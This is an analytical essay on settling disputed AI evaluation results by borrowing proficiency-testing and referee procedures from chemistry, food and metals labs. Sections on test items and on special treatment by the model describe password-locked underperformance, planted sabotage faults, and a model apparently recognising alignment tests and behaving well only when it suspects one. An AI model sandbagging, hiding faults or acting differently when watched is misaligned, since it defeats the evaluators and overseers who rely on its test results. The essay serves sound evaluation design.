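Choosing σ_pt is partly a judgement about what the measurement is for. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, point out that a buyer of scrap gold needs a measurement with an error of less than one part in a thousand. For copper in soil, an error of one part in ten is probably acceptable if the only question is whether a sample near 20 parts per million exceeds a limit of 200. They recommend basing σ_pt on such needs. ISO/IEC 17043 also allows organisers to calculate σ_pt from the scatter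 of the participants' results, which makes the test easier to pass when the field as a whole performs badly. If the water laboratories' results had a standard deviation of 6, the result of 26 would get a z-score of 1.0 and pass.

If the assigned value has a standard uncertainty of 1 microgram per litre, the organiser should account for it with a modified score, 6 / √(2² + 1²), or 2.7. The laboratory then gets a warning instead of a failure. Organisers usually try to keep this uncertainty below 0.3σ_pt, or 0.6 micrograms per litre in the example.

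After a bad score, Thompson and colleagues advise a laboratory to look first for wrong weights or faulty calculations, then to measure the sample again in its next routine run. If the result is still poor, the laboratory can measure samples from earlier rounds, whose values it now knows. Errors on those too would suggest a faulty procedure, while correct results would suggest that something unusual in the new sample interfered. Whatever the cause, the bad score stands. Under their protocol, a laboratory can't withdraw or correct a result, even to fix a typing error, because the scheme tests reporting as well as measurement.

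The ISO/IEC standard requires that whoever decides an appeal had no part in the original decision. But the organiser remains responsible for the outcome, and the standard doesn't require the organiser to submit to an outside body. Organisers that score purely by formula usually handle objections as complaints rather than appeals.

### From a good record to a disputed result

Suppose evaluator A makes a serious error in 2% of its tests and evaluator B in 10%. If their errors are independent, A will be wrong and B right 1.8% of the time (0.02 × 0.90), and B will be wrong and A right 9.8% of the time (0.10 × 0.98). When they disagree about a model and exactly one of them has made an error, the probability that it was A is 1.8 / (1.8 + 9.8), or about 16%.

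The records favour A by more than five to one, which is useful if there is no other evidence. But the disagreement has lowered the probability that A's result is sound from 98% to 84%, and a review of the transcripts could easily outweigh the records.

Learning the two error rates would also take a long time. An evaluator that fails 10% of proficiency items has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. An evaluator would need 29 consecutive passes to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10%. Chemistry schemes normally run two to ten rounds a year, so at one item per round this would take about three years at best. By then the evaluator would probably have replaced its harness and many of its staff.

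Thompson and colleagues warn that success with one substance doesn't show that a laboratory can measure an unrelated one. Similarly, an evaluator with a good record on hacking exercises may be poor at testing for biological weapons knowledge. Thompson and colleagues also reject ranking laboratories on a single round. A laboratory that scores 0.3 isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1.7, because a competent laboratory's scores vary that much by chance.

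A proficiency testing record can't show which side to believe when both did their work properly but measured different things. OpenAI and Epoch AI could both have had perfect records and still published their conflicting FrontierMath scores.

Confidentiality also limits the use of records. Schemes normally identify laboratories only by code. Under the chemists' protocol, a laboratory may publish its own scores but not a comparison with other participants, so it could publicize only its good rounds. A scheme meant to inform public disputes about AI should require each evaluator to publish all its scores or none.

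### Special care for test samples

Participants in proficiency testing usually know which samples are tests. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) examined whether this mattered. The researchers added drugs to some samples of drug-free urine, at levels typical of casual use, and left others as blanks. Fifty commercial laboratories received samples both openly and blind, meaning without knowing that they came from the researchers. The laboratories were less accurate on the blind samples. Blind testing was also difficult to organise.

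A later study, *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001), measured the difference more closely by sending up to 42 certified laboratories the same material both openly and disguised as patients' blood. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories failed on 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

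In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and blind samples. Parsons and colleagues are fairly unconcerned, since most of the differences were too small to matter clinically. The differences matter more to anyone who relies on a pass, because seven of the 22 laboratories passed overall on the open samples but would have failed on the blind ones, which reflected their routine work.

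Laboratories can take special care with a test sample without being dishonest. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a 2025 paper on veterinary laboratories, describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they measure a customer's sample once. Suppose a laboratory has no bias, but its single measurements have a standard deviation of 1.5 times σ_pt. It would score outside ±2 about 18% of the time. If it averages four measurements, this falls to 0.8%, so its record looks excellent. The paper also mentions laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test, though this evidence is anecdotal.

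Open tests can also be too easy. *Blind testing in firearms*, a 2022 paper, cites several researchers who found this in forensic science, where analysts compare bullets or fingerprints. It also notes that the packaging and paperwork of open tests differ from those of real cases.

The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore runs blind tests in six of its sections, including toxicology and firearms, alongside the open tests that its accreditation requires. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre first studied the way evidence reached each section, so that it could make the invented cases look ordinary. This is easier for a laboratory testing its own staff than for an outside organiser, who needs a convincing customer to send the sample.

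### Copied answers

A laboratory can also get another laboratory's help with a proficiency test, though US rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on medical testing, prohibit this. *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, an earlier version of the rules, barred laboratories from discussing results with each other before the deadline, even between sites of the same organisation. If the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, found that a laboratory had intentionally sent a test sample to another for analysis, it had to revoke the laboratory's certificate for at least a year. The owner then could not own or operate any laboratory for two years, which could be disastrous for a hospital group with several.

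The rule caught people who were not cheating. Laboratories often send certain patient samples elsewhere for a confirmatory test, and an employee or an automated system could easily do the same with a proficiency sample. According to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* (2015), CMS treated a referral as intentional if the staff had meant to send the sample, even if they had not meant to break the rules. The Dark Report (2012), a trade newsletter, described how Ohio State University's medical center reported its own inadvertent referral and then faced losing its licence and its Medicare payments for laboratory work.

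During the House debate, a supporter of reform complained that the law did not let CMS consider the circumstances or the laboratory's good faith (Congressional Record, 2012). The *Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012*, which became law that December, changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on revocation and let CMS replace the two-year ban with a lesser penalty. *PT referral rules bring regulatory relief for labs* attributes the Act to outrage over penalties for innocent mistakes. The article appeared in CAP Today, which is published by the College of American Pathologists, a group that lobbied for the change.

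CMS now reserves its harshest penalties for laboratories that refer proficiency testing samples to another laboratory more than once or report another laboratory's results as their own, according to CAP Today. These laboratories lose their certificate for a year, and their owner and operator are banned for at least as long. Under the regulation published by FindLaw, a first referral still breaks the rules if it was for confirmatory testing that the laboratory would also have ordered for a patient, but CMS does not count it as intentional. A laboratory that receives another's proficiency testing sample must report it to CMS.

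The softer law seems better, because a penalty that could close a hospital laboratory for reporting its own mistake gave other laboratories a strong reason not to report theirs.

AI evaluators would need a similar distinction. Many of them routinely use a language model to grade transcripts, and two evaluators that use the same model will share its errors. A scheme is meant to test evaluators' ordinary work, so it should not ban the tools they ordinarily use. But it should record which tools each evaluator used, so that nobody mistakes agreement between evaluators with the same grading model for independent confirmation.

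### An error that everyone shares

Laboratories can make the same error even without copying each other. Thompson and colleagues note that most chemistry schemes use the participants' consensus as the assigned value because there is seldom a practical alternative. Some schemes instead compare each laboratory only with its peer group, the others that use the same method. Both ways of grading can hide an error that the laboratories share.

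In a hypothetical example, the true value is 100 and σ_pt is 5. Four-fifths of the laboratories use method A, which gives 115, and the rest use method B, which gives 100.

| Source of the assigned value | Assigned value | Method A's z-score | Method B's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average of all participants | 112 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Average of each peer group | 115 for A, 100 for B | 0 | 0 |

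Scoring laboratories against the average of all participants gives the accurate ones a warning and passes the inaccurate ones. Scoring each laboratory against a peer group that uses the same method gives every laboratory a perfect score, even though the two methods differ by 15%. Organisers have a good reason to use peer groups, because a processed sample may not be commutable and may affect one method more than another. But a peer-group score can't help settle a dispute between users of different methods.

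A laboratory that suspects the consensus is wrong should send its evidence to the organiser, who can see which methods the others used. Thompson and colleagues say that such laboratories have often noticed the problem because they understand the chemistry better than the majority. An AI evaluator with an unusually good harness could likewise notice that the consensus is wrong.

A consensus value is also too uncertain when there are few participants. If their results scatter by about σ_pt, the organiser needs at least 12 of them to keep the uncertainty of a simple average within the target of 0.3σ_pt. Probably fewer than a dozen independent evaluators are equipped to test the same dangerous capability in a frontier model. An AI scheme would therefore do better with items whose correct answers the organiser knows in advance.

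### What could evaluators receive as a test item?

The simplest test item is a set of transcripts. ISO/IEC allows data sets as test items, and medical schemes already ask participants to interpret the same stained blood films. An organiser could send evaluators 100 transcripts, 20 of which contain cheating, and ask them to find it. An evaluator that found 18 of the 20 would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. This would be a cheap way to test cheating detection, which strongly affected METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

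The organiser would have to decide how to handle transcripts on which experts disagree. In schemes without numerical results, an organiser may require, for example, 80% agreement among experts before accepting an assigned value. Applied to cheating, this rule would remove the borderline transcripts, which are the most likely to cause a dispute. Evaluators could all do well on the remaining transcripts and still disagree about a real model.

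To test elicitation, an organiser could train a model to perform badly on programming tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. Suppose the model scores 64% with the password and σ_pt is 4 points. An evaluator that gets 52% without the password has a z-score of −3.0. If an evaluator gets 76%, the organiser should check its transcripts for cheating before calling the result an error, because the evaluator may have built a better harness than the organiser's.

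A more ambitious test item is a model with a planted fault, such as inserting security holes into code for one customer. As with the urine samples, the organiser would need to include some models without a planted fault, or an evaluator could pass by reporting a fault every time. With eight models, an evaluator that guessed by coin toss would get at least seven right only 3.5% of the time. The organiser could also weight mistakes by their consequences, such as three penalty points for a missed fault and one for a false alarm.

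Blanks are harder to make for AI than for drug testing. The organiser knows which fault it planted but can't be sure that the models it uses as blanks have no faults. If an evaluator reports a fault in a blank, it may have made a mistake or found a problem that the organiser missed. Somebody would have to examine the evidence before scoring the report as a false alarm. ISO/IEC lets an organiser conclude that an item was unsuitable or that its assigned value was wrong, but the scheme's plan should provide for this in advance.

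### Does a planted fault behave like a natural one?

The organiser's training may also produce a different fault from the intended one. A model trained to sabotage one customer's code might write worse code for everybody. The organiser can test for this, but only with its own evaluation methods, which may have the same weaknesses as the participants'.

Even a planted fault that works as intended may not be commutable. An organiser would probably plant it with brief extra training on a narrow set of examples. This might leave traces that a natural fault, formed gradually over the model's whole training, would not. Or the organiser might train the model to deny the fault so thoroughly that it is harder to find than a natural one.

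Either difference could reverse the ranking of two evaluators. Suppose one studies the model's behaviour and finds 9 of 10 natural faults but 5 of 10 planted ones. The other examines the model's internal workings and finds 4 of 10 natural faults but 9 of 10 planted ones. A scheme that used only planted faults would rank the second evaluator higher, although the first would be far more useful for testing a real model.

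Organisers could check for this by including some natural faults, which no one has planted. Developers sometimes find a fault in a checkpoint and fix it before release, and an organiser could ask them for the faulty version. Evaluators would not have read about the fault. But the organiser would have to trust the developer's account of what was wrong, and the developer's own results could not count in that round. The collection would also contain only faults that somebody had already detected, so an evaluator could find them all and still miss subtler ones.

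ISO/IEC recognises that new fields may lack valid methods, suitable items or enough participants for a proficiency scheme, and suggests trial rounds without scores. AI evaluation probably needs several such rounds. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, but basing accreditation on planted faults would be unwise before anyone knows how well success at finding them predicts success at finding natural ones.

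### Special treatment by the evaluator

An evaluator that knows it is being graded can take more care than usual, as the blood laboratories did. In an open proficiency round, it could put its best people on one model for a month, whereas METR had only ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5. The score would show what the evaluator can do at its best, which may be a poor guide to a report written in two weeks.

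A blind round would need a developer to submit the planted model as if it were an ordinary checkpoint, with the usual contract and deadline. This would be a realistic test, but a small evaluator with little time to spare would have to delay work on real models to evaluate a decoy. The organiser would also have to step in before the evaluator published an alarming report about a model that nobody planned to release. Evaluators might accept an occasional decoy if they had agreed to the practice beforehand, without knowing the dates.

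The Houston approach would be cheaper. An evaluator's own quality staff could slip transcripts with known cheating into the normal review queue and count how many the reviewers caught. This would measure routine performance, though not elicitation, and the evaluator could do it every week.

### Special treatment by the model

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model can sometimes detect a proficiency test, and it may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. This can happen even when the evaluator doesn't know the round is a test, so hiding the test from the evaluator and hiding it from the model are separate problems.

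In Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5, the model showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples in which Apollo had suggested that high scores might block its release. OpenAI reports that the figure was 0% in comparison samples, so the suggestion, rather than the questions, probably revealed the test. The model scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task, but those scores can't show how it would have behaved if it had never suspected a test. The 52% covers only suspicions that appeared in the model's reasoning text.

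Evaluators in a proficiency scheme could also share an error if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and ten evaluators examine it with obviously artificial scenarios. All ten will see good behaviour. If the assigned value is their consensus, they will all score well, while an eleventh evaluator who finds the misbehaviour with a more realistic scenario will look like the outlier.

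A planted fault would prevent this, because the organiser would know the right answer. The organiser could train a model to misbehave only in situations that seem real to it, then see which evaluators observed the fault. This may be the most valuable item a scheme could include, because realistic scenarios are hard to build and evaluators have few ways to check whether theirs work. The organiser would first have to confirm that the fault appears reliably in realistic conditions, so it would need at least one scenario that the model does not recognise as a test.

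The scheme would also have to specify what evaluators may see. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to its models' reasoning text since GPT-5, and Apollo used it to calculate the 52%. An evaluator without this access would have seen only GPT-5.5's nearly perfect scores and had little reason to doubt them. If such an evaluator missed a planted fault in a proficiency test, its low score would partly reflect its limited access, so the organiser should give all evaluators the same access or grade those with different access separately.

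## Can a neutral umpire decide by testing again?

A good proficiency record makes an evaluator more credible, but it doesn't show whether a particular disputed result is right. A neutral laboratory can check the result more directly by testing the same thing again. Food inspectors and metal traders prepare for this by sealing part of the original sample. Traders call the neutral laboratory an umpire, and food chemists call it a referee.

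An AI model would in some ways make a better sealed sample than food or ore, because every copy is identical and testing doesn't use it up. But the developer of a closed model usually has the only copies, and an umpire that repeats a bad test will probably get the same bad result.

### The third part of the sample

A British food inspector who takes a formal sample normally divides it into three parts. One goes to a public analyst, the scientist who tests food for local authorities. Another goes to the food business, which has the right to get it tested. The third stays in reserve. If the first two results conflict, it goes to the Government Chemist, who looks independently at both the analysis and its interpretation, according to Food Safety News' *Government chemist sees cases reduce because of pandemic* (2021).

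The role dates from the Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875. The Act let a court send a sample to the government's chemists at Somerset House in London, on its own initiative or at either side's request (Walker, 2018, *Referee cases*). The laboratory became a private company, LGC, in 1996, under an agreement that preserved its public duties. A government department still funds the referee work, and a group drawn from regulators, industry, consumer bodies and universities oversees it.

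The Government Chemist typically receives 10 to 14 cases a year. Each takes far more work than a routine test. The standard plan is three measurements on each of three days (Government Chemist, 2025). A second scientist witnesses the important steps, and statisticians check the data independently.

The referee sided with the public analyst in 70.2% of cases from the 2014–17 programme and with the food business in 29.2%, so a business with a serious objection has a reasonable chance of winning. The 29.2% is not the public analysts' overall error rate, because businesses have little reason to contest a result that clears their product.

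The results were more evenly split in nine disputes about rice products from China. The public analyst had found genetically modified material in all nine. Elahi (2024), in *Preventing miscarriages of justice*, reports that the referee found it in five and cleared the other four.

Occasionally the referee's result is very different from the official one. Hancock's *Review of Referee Cases* (2023) describes a sample of peanuts in which an official laboratory had reported 0.2 mg/kg of a pesticide, twice the legal limit. The referee found 0.009 mg/kg, which settled the dispute about the limit but left open whether the seller should have described the peanuts as organic.

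When a result is close to the limit, the referee also needs a decision rule. A sample of jasmine tea contained 0.0115 mg/kg of another pesticide, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.0046 mg/kg, and the referee passed it because of that uncertainty. The referee measured 0.021 mg/kg of a third pesticide in frozen okra and failed it, because the lowest plausible value after allowing for uncertainty was 0.013, still above the limit of 0.01. This rule, called guarded rejection, fails a sample only if the result is over the limit even after allowing for uncertainty. Guarded acceptance, which passes a sample only if the result is within the limit even after allowing for uncertainty, would have failed the tea too.

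Sometimes a dispute can be resolved without another test. In a 2024 dispute over passion fruit, the official laboratory had reported 0.08 mg/kg of a pesticide. Before the third part of the sample reached the referee, the laboratory found a mistake in its calculation and changed its result to "not detected".

Other cases never reach the referee because the business's part of the sample was lost or never tested, or because poor labelling broke the chain of custody, the record of who held the sample and when.

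### The right to a second opinion in the EU

EU law gives food businesses a similar but weaker right. Under Article 35 of Regulation 2017/625, a business can pay another qualified expert to review the documents behind an official test. If the business asks at the time of sampling, the authority must take enough material for a second opinion where feasible. If the dispute continues, member states can choose whether to let the business ask another official laboratory to test again.

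A request for a second opinion doesn't stop the authority from acting promptly to contain a risk. The same rule would make sense for AI. If an evaluator found that a model gave dangerous help to novices, the developer could keep temporary safeguards in place while an umpire worked.

### The Codex procedure

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, has guidelines for disputes between two countries' food authorities (CXG 70-2009). They apply when an importing country's test fails a consignment that the exporting country considers acceptable, and only if both countries agree to use them. Ideally the importing country has already divided its laboratory sample into three practically identical parts. Oficina Nacional de Normalización's *Directrices para la solución de controversias sobre los resultados (de ensayos) analíticos* (2012), an identical Cuban edition,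 gives the steps:

1. The two authorities exchange their laboratories' records, including raw data, calculations, repeat measurements and quality-control results. Each authority then reconsiders its own conclusion.
2. If they still disagree, a laboratory tests one of the reserve parts. The importing country's laboratory can do this with an expert from the exporting country present, or the exporting country can choose another laboratory.
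3. The authorities compare the new result with the importing country's original one. If the difference is less than their combined expanded uncertainty, the original verdict stands.
4. If the dispute continues, a laboratory acceptable to both countries tests the remaining material. If they can't agree on one, the importing country may choose. The authorities discard both earlier results and rely on the new one.

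The first step, comparing how each side ran its test, takes little effort and can end the dispute by itself. Epoch AI and OpenAI never completed this step in their dispute over o3-mini, because Epoch didn't fully know OpenAI's methods. If they had exchanged harnesses, time limits and lists of problems, they could probably have explained most of the gap between their results without running any more tests.

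The comparison in step 3 is the E_n test, and it favours the importing country. Suppose the legal limit is 10, the original result is 12 ± 2 and the retest gives 9.5 ± 2. The results differ by 2.5, which is within the allowed difference of 2.8, so the consignment stays rejected even though the retest result is below the limit. If the retest had an uncertainty of only 1, the allowed difference would be 2.2 and the exporter could continue. A less precise retest therefore tends to leave the original result in place. An AI procedure that copied this rule would need to set a minimum number of tasks for the rerun.

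Not all food officials welcomed a fixed procedure. Codex Alimentarius' *Other Business and Future Work* records one committee's objections to an earlier proposal. Delegations found it too technical and thought its prescriptive rules might restrict countries' rights under trade agreements. They also asked who would pay for new samples and how long a dispute could take. The later guidelines avoid some of these problems by requiring both countries' consent and excluding disputes about sampling. For perishable goods, they recommend exchanging records and testing the reserve part at the same time. This approach would suit AI models, which developers may replace within months.

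### An umpire in the metals trade

Buyers of metal ore routinely use umpires, because a small difference in a measurement can be worth a lot of money. In a hypothetical sale, a smelter buys 10,000 tonnes of lead concentrate (ore with much of the waste rock removed) at a price that depends on the percentage of lead. The seller and buyer take a joint sample when the cargo arrives and divide the sample into sealed packets, including one for an umpire. Each side has a packet tested, and they exchange results simultaneously so that neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's.

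The seller reports 62.4% lead and the buyer 61.6%. Their contract has a splitting limit of 0.5 percentage points, meaning they use the average if the results differ by no more than that. The gap is 0.8 points, so they send the sealed packet to an umpire, who finds 61.8%.

Under a common rule, the middle of the three results is final, so the smelter pays for 61.8%. The seller also pays the umpire's fee, because its figure was 0.6 points from the umpire's and the buyer's was only 0.2 points away. At a lead price of $2,000 a tonne, ignoring the usual deductions, the seller receives $120,000 less than it claimed.

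The middle-value rule limits what either side can gain by exaggerating. If the final figure were the average of all three results, the seller could claim 63.4% instead of 62.4% and receive about $67,000 more. Under the middle-value rule, the same exaggeration would gain it nothing. The final figure can never exceed the higher of the other two results, however high the seller's claim.

A seller can still gain from a small exaggeration. Suppose it measured 62.0% but reports 62.1%, and the buyer reports 61.6%. The gap is exactly 0.5 points, so the parties average their results and the seller earns an extra $10,000. But the seller has to commit to its figure before it sees the buyer's. If the buyer had reported 61.5%, the gap would have been 0.6 points and the umpire would have tested the sample. The risk of losing money on the umpire's result deters exaggeration much more than the fee does,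 since the fee is usually small compared with the value of a large cargo.

### Petroleum laboratories keep the earlier results

The oil industry has two similar standards for deciding whether a fuel meets its specification, ISO 4259-2 and the American ASTM D3244. Both rely on the test method's reproducibility limit, *R*. If their results differ by no more than *R*, the supplier and buyer can usually use the average to decide. If the gap is larger, the two laboratories first check their work and test again. A third laboratory comes in only if they still disagree.

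The third laboratory does not simply overrule the others. Broadly, the parties average all three results if they agree well enough, and otherwise drop the one furthest from the rest. This can produce a different final figure from the Codex or metals rules. The table applies each rule to the lead cargo, with *R* at 0.5 points:

| Rule | Final figure if the umpire finds 61.8% | Final figure if the umpire finds 61.2% |
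|---|---|---|
| Codex: the third laboratory's result replaces the others | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| Metals: the middle value | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| Petroleum: the average after dropping the outlier | 61.7% | 61.4% |

The Codex rule depends most on the umpire's skill. The petroleum rule protects better against one bad result, but it can also discard the best one.

The two petroleum standards treat results near a limit differently. ISO 4259-2 sets a fixed margin of 0.59*R* for a single result. If a fuel may contain at most 10 mg/kg of sulphur and *R* is 2, a supplier can be 95% confident the fuel complies only if the result is 8.8 or less. A buyer needs a result above 11.2 to be equally confident that it doesn't. ASTM D3244 lets the parties choose the margin according to how serious a mistake would be. That flexibility seems better suited to AI, where the harm from a wrong result varies much more.

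### How an umpire can get it wrong

An umpire's result is also uncertain. Suppose the cargo really contains 62.1% lead, slightly nearer the seller's 62.4% than the buyer's 61.6%, and the umpire's standard uncertainty is 0.2 points. The umpire would side with the buyer 31% of the time.

Walker (2016), in *Government Chemist Programme Referee Cases Update*, quotes the American judge Robert Jackson, who wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final", and asks whether the same is true of the Government Chemist. He thinks careful work usually justifies confidence in the referee, but names uneven samples, untried methods and the limits of current science as reasons for doubt.

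The parts of a sample may differ. Aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce, can be concentrated in a few nuts, so inspectors combine up to 100 small samples from one consignment. Even so, SCI's *Beyond reasonable doubt* (2012) describes a consignment in which the referee found one sub-sample over the limit and two under it. The consignment failed because one sub-sample over the limit was enough. If the referee had received only one of the other two, the referee would have contradicted a public analyst who was right.

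An umpire who uses the standard method can also repeat its errors. The usual test for sulphites, a group of preservatives, heats food in acid and measures the sulphur dioxide that comes off. Dried garlic can produce sulphur dioxide in this test even if nobody has added a preservative, so two laboratories could agree on a false positive. Walker's 2018 account of a disputed seaweed snack containing garlic describes a more specific method that avoids the problem.

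A case about ground cumin shows the value of using several methods. Test kits had suggested that the spice contained almond, which could endanger people with an allergy. The referee tried three kits, which gave readings of 11.1, 1.4 and 3.3 mg/kg for the same sample. The kits use antibodies that react to several related plants. A DNA test then found mahaleb, a spice made from cherry seeds, and mass spectrometry found no protein fragments specific to almond. A referee using only one of the kits would probably have confirmed the mistake.

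Better testing doesn't always produce an answer either. In one dispute, a public analyst identified squid in a packet as an Argentine species, while the seller's laboratory identified it as the New Zealand squid on the label. The referee sequenced the squid's DNA, which matched both species about equally well because scientists had sequenced too few specimens of either. Both laboratories were justified in their reports. The referee could explain why they disagreed but couldn't identify the squid.

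*Why do labs get it wrong?* (Walker, 2020) lists eight causes of error from such cases. The first three are poorly planned sampling, incorrect sampling and a broken chain of custody. Even a perfect retest cannot correct these errors, because the umpire is testing the wrong material.

### What should AI evaluators seal?

For an AI evaluation, the sealed sample would have to include everything that could change the score: the checkpoint, its safeguards, the harness, the tasks and the grading system. It should also include the original transcripts, so the umpire can look for cheating and broken tasks before running anything.

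Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, say that five items are enough to reproduce a run of an AI agent: the version of the test environment, the task specification, the agent's configuration, the settings that control how it chooses words, and the random seed. This checklist is useful but probably too optimistic for closed models, whose outputs can vary even with identical settings. The umpire can instead repeat the whole test several times and check whether the original score falls within the normal range, without having to reproduce every run.

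Retesting is easier for AI than for food, because an umpire could run the same checkpoint thousands of times without using it up. In a recent case about vodka, the Government Chemist (2026) did not check for methanol or propanol because too little of the sample was left.

But the umpire shouldn't simply build its own harness and report a third score. In the earlier example, a developer reports 55% on a test of a hazardous capability and an evaluator reports 64%. If the umpire uses a simple harness and gets 57%, then under the middle-value rule 57% becomes final and the evaluator pays for the test. That would be wrong if the evaluator's 64% was genuine, because a lower score from a weak harness doesn't disprove a higher score from a stronger one.

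The umpire should instead run both sides' harnesses:

| Umpire's result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 55% with the developer's harness, 64% with the evaluator's | Both reported correctly, and the harness caused the gap |
| About 64% with both | The developer made an error or had a faulty setup |
| About 55% with both | The evaluator made an error or had a faulty setup |

The first case is like the squid dispute, since both laboratories' work was justified. If the umpire finds no cheating in the extra successes, the evaluator's figure should stand.

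The umpire could settle a dispute over whether the evaluator tested the wrong checkpoint in much the same way, by running the evaluator's test on both versions. It could do less to settle a dispute over a scoring rule, such as whether cheating counts as failure, because, unlike a food referee, it would have no law to apply.

### Who should keep the checkpoint?

The developer is the obvious keeper of the model copy, because few developers would let their weights leave the company, but it is also a party to the dispute. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could substitute one version of a model for another between a test and its commercial release. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't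 need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. This would help honest parties avoid confusion, but a dishonest developer could attach the right identifier to the wrong model. A stronger safeguard would be a cryptographic hash, a short string that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. The developer could give the umpire a hash of the model's weights on the first day of the evaluation. If the weights file produced the same hash a year later, the umpire would know that nobody had changed it.

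The hash still wouldn't prove that the developer's servers were running that file. The umpire would have to load the model itself or watch the developer's engineers do it. Bucknall and colleagues think that cryptographic methods may eventually guarantee that the tested and released versions match.

Evaluation contracts should also specify what happens if the sealed sample is missing. Under a reasonable rule, a developer that can't produce the checkpoint couldn't dispute the score by blaming the model version, and an evaluator that has lost its harness or transcripts couldn't rely on them. Otherwise, a party with a weak case might benefit from losing the evidence.

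Withdrawing a model from the market need not end a dispute, because an umpire could still test the model if its developer had preserved it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is a helpful precedent, but an umpire would also need the old safeguards and the software that ran the model. If a developer had fixed a weakness in its filters, it would have to keep the faulty version where the public could not reach it. Prerelease versions, such as the December 2024 version of o3, would need to be preserved too.

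Testing the old checkpoint shows whether the evaluator's report was right. If the developer has changed the model since, the umpire should also run the same test on the current version, which is the one that can now cause harm.

### Test questions lose their value when shared

Testing an AI model tends to use up the questions, much as testing food uses up the sample, because anyone who sees the questions could train a model on the answers. The developer of a closed model could record every prompt that reaches its servers. Some developers offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether this applies to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. They say this risk is why o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The benchmark's creators kept their fully private set away from the developer's servers.

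Evaluators could divide their tasks the way food inspectors divide samples. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 comparable tasks, uses a random 200 in its test and seals the other 100. In a dispute, the umpire would run the original 200 to check the evaluator's work and the sealed 100 to see whether the model does equally well on tasks the developer has never seen. If the model scored 80% on the original tasks and 55% on the sealed ones, the developer might have trained it on the originals.

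The sealed set would be less useful for settling a dispute over a small difference in scores. If a model's true success rate is 60%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard uncertainty of 4.9 points, so the umpire could easily get 55% or 64% by chance. Sealing more tasks would help, but good tasks are expensive to write, and the evaluator could have used them to make its original result more precise.

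Splitting the questions also can't settle a dispute about the answer key, because the developer has to see a question to argue that its official answer is wrong. The FrontierMath compromise, disclosing only the disputed questions and then retiring them, would work here too. If the questions concern biological weapons or hacking, the umpire might need to keep them private and have specialists with security clearance judge the objections.

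### Could an umpire protect both sides' secrets?

Bucknall and colleagues consider three ways to protect the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. The simplest is a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and passes each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that let someone audit a model without learning its secrets, but in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work aimed at guaranteeing that the company running the servers wasn't recording the evaluator's prompts.

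The third option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that can run a program while hiding its contents from the machine's owner. Researchers have demonstrated such an evaluation, but it worked only for benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Long tests in which an agent uses tools would be harder.

A human intermediary therefore seems the best choice for now, and the umpire could fill that role. It would hold the evaluator's sealed questions and the hash of the developer's checkpoint from the start, then run any retest on hardware it had inspected. An umpire appointed after a dispute had begun would have much less evidence to rely on.

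The umpire should still accept technical advice. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who, after reading a report by the group now called METR, thought they could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. But a developer that helps run the umpire's test could influence it. Both sides could instead give the umpire written instructions before the retest. The umpire would then decide which to follow and record its reasons.

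### Few organisations could do the job

An umpire would need skilled staff, strong security and the trust of both sides. The government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States are probably the best equipped, and a few nonprofits such as METR have much of the necessary skill. But these organisations already evaluate the leading models, so the umpire in one dispute could easily be a party to the next. METR's review of the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's July incident is the nearest example of such umpiring, and METR has also evaluated Anthropic's models.

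The Government Chemist shows one way to keep such an organisation ready between disputes. It has too few cases to support a large laboratory, so its public funding also pays for research on measurements that may cause disputes later, such as detecting allergens in plant-based milk. An AI umpire could likewise build harnesses and check answer keys when it has few cases. In Britain, the department that funds the Government Chemist also contains the AI Security Institute, so it has experience of both settling disputes and evaluating AI. It would still have to keep an AI umpire well separated from the institute, because the umpire might have to reject the institute's results.

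The metals trade's rule that the loser pays would work poorly for AI evaluations. Rerunning a long test on a frontier model can cost far more than a metal assay, and a large developer could afford the bill much more easily than a nonprofit. Evaluators might withdraw sound findings rather than risk having to pay. It would be fairer for developers to fund the umpire through a fixed annual levy, and for either side to pay a small fee if it brings a dispute it could have resolved by reading the other's records.

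## Can an industry body, a regulator or a court decide?

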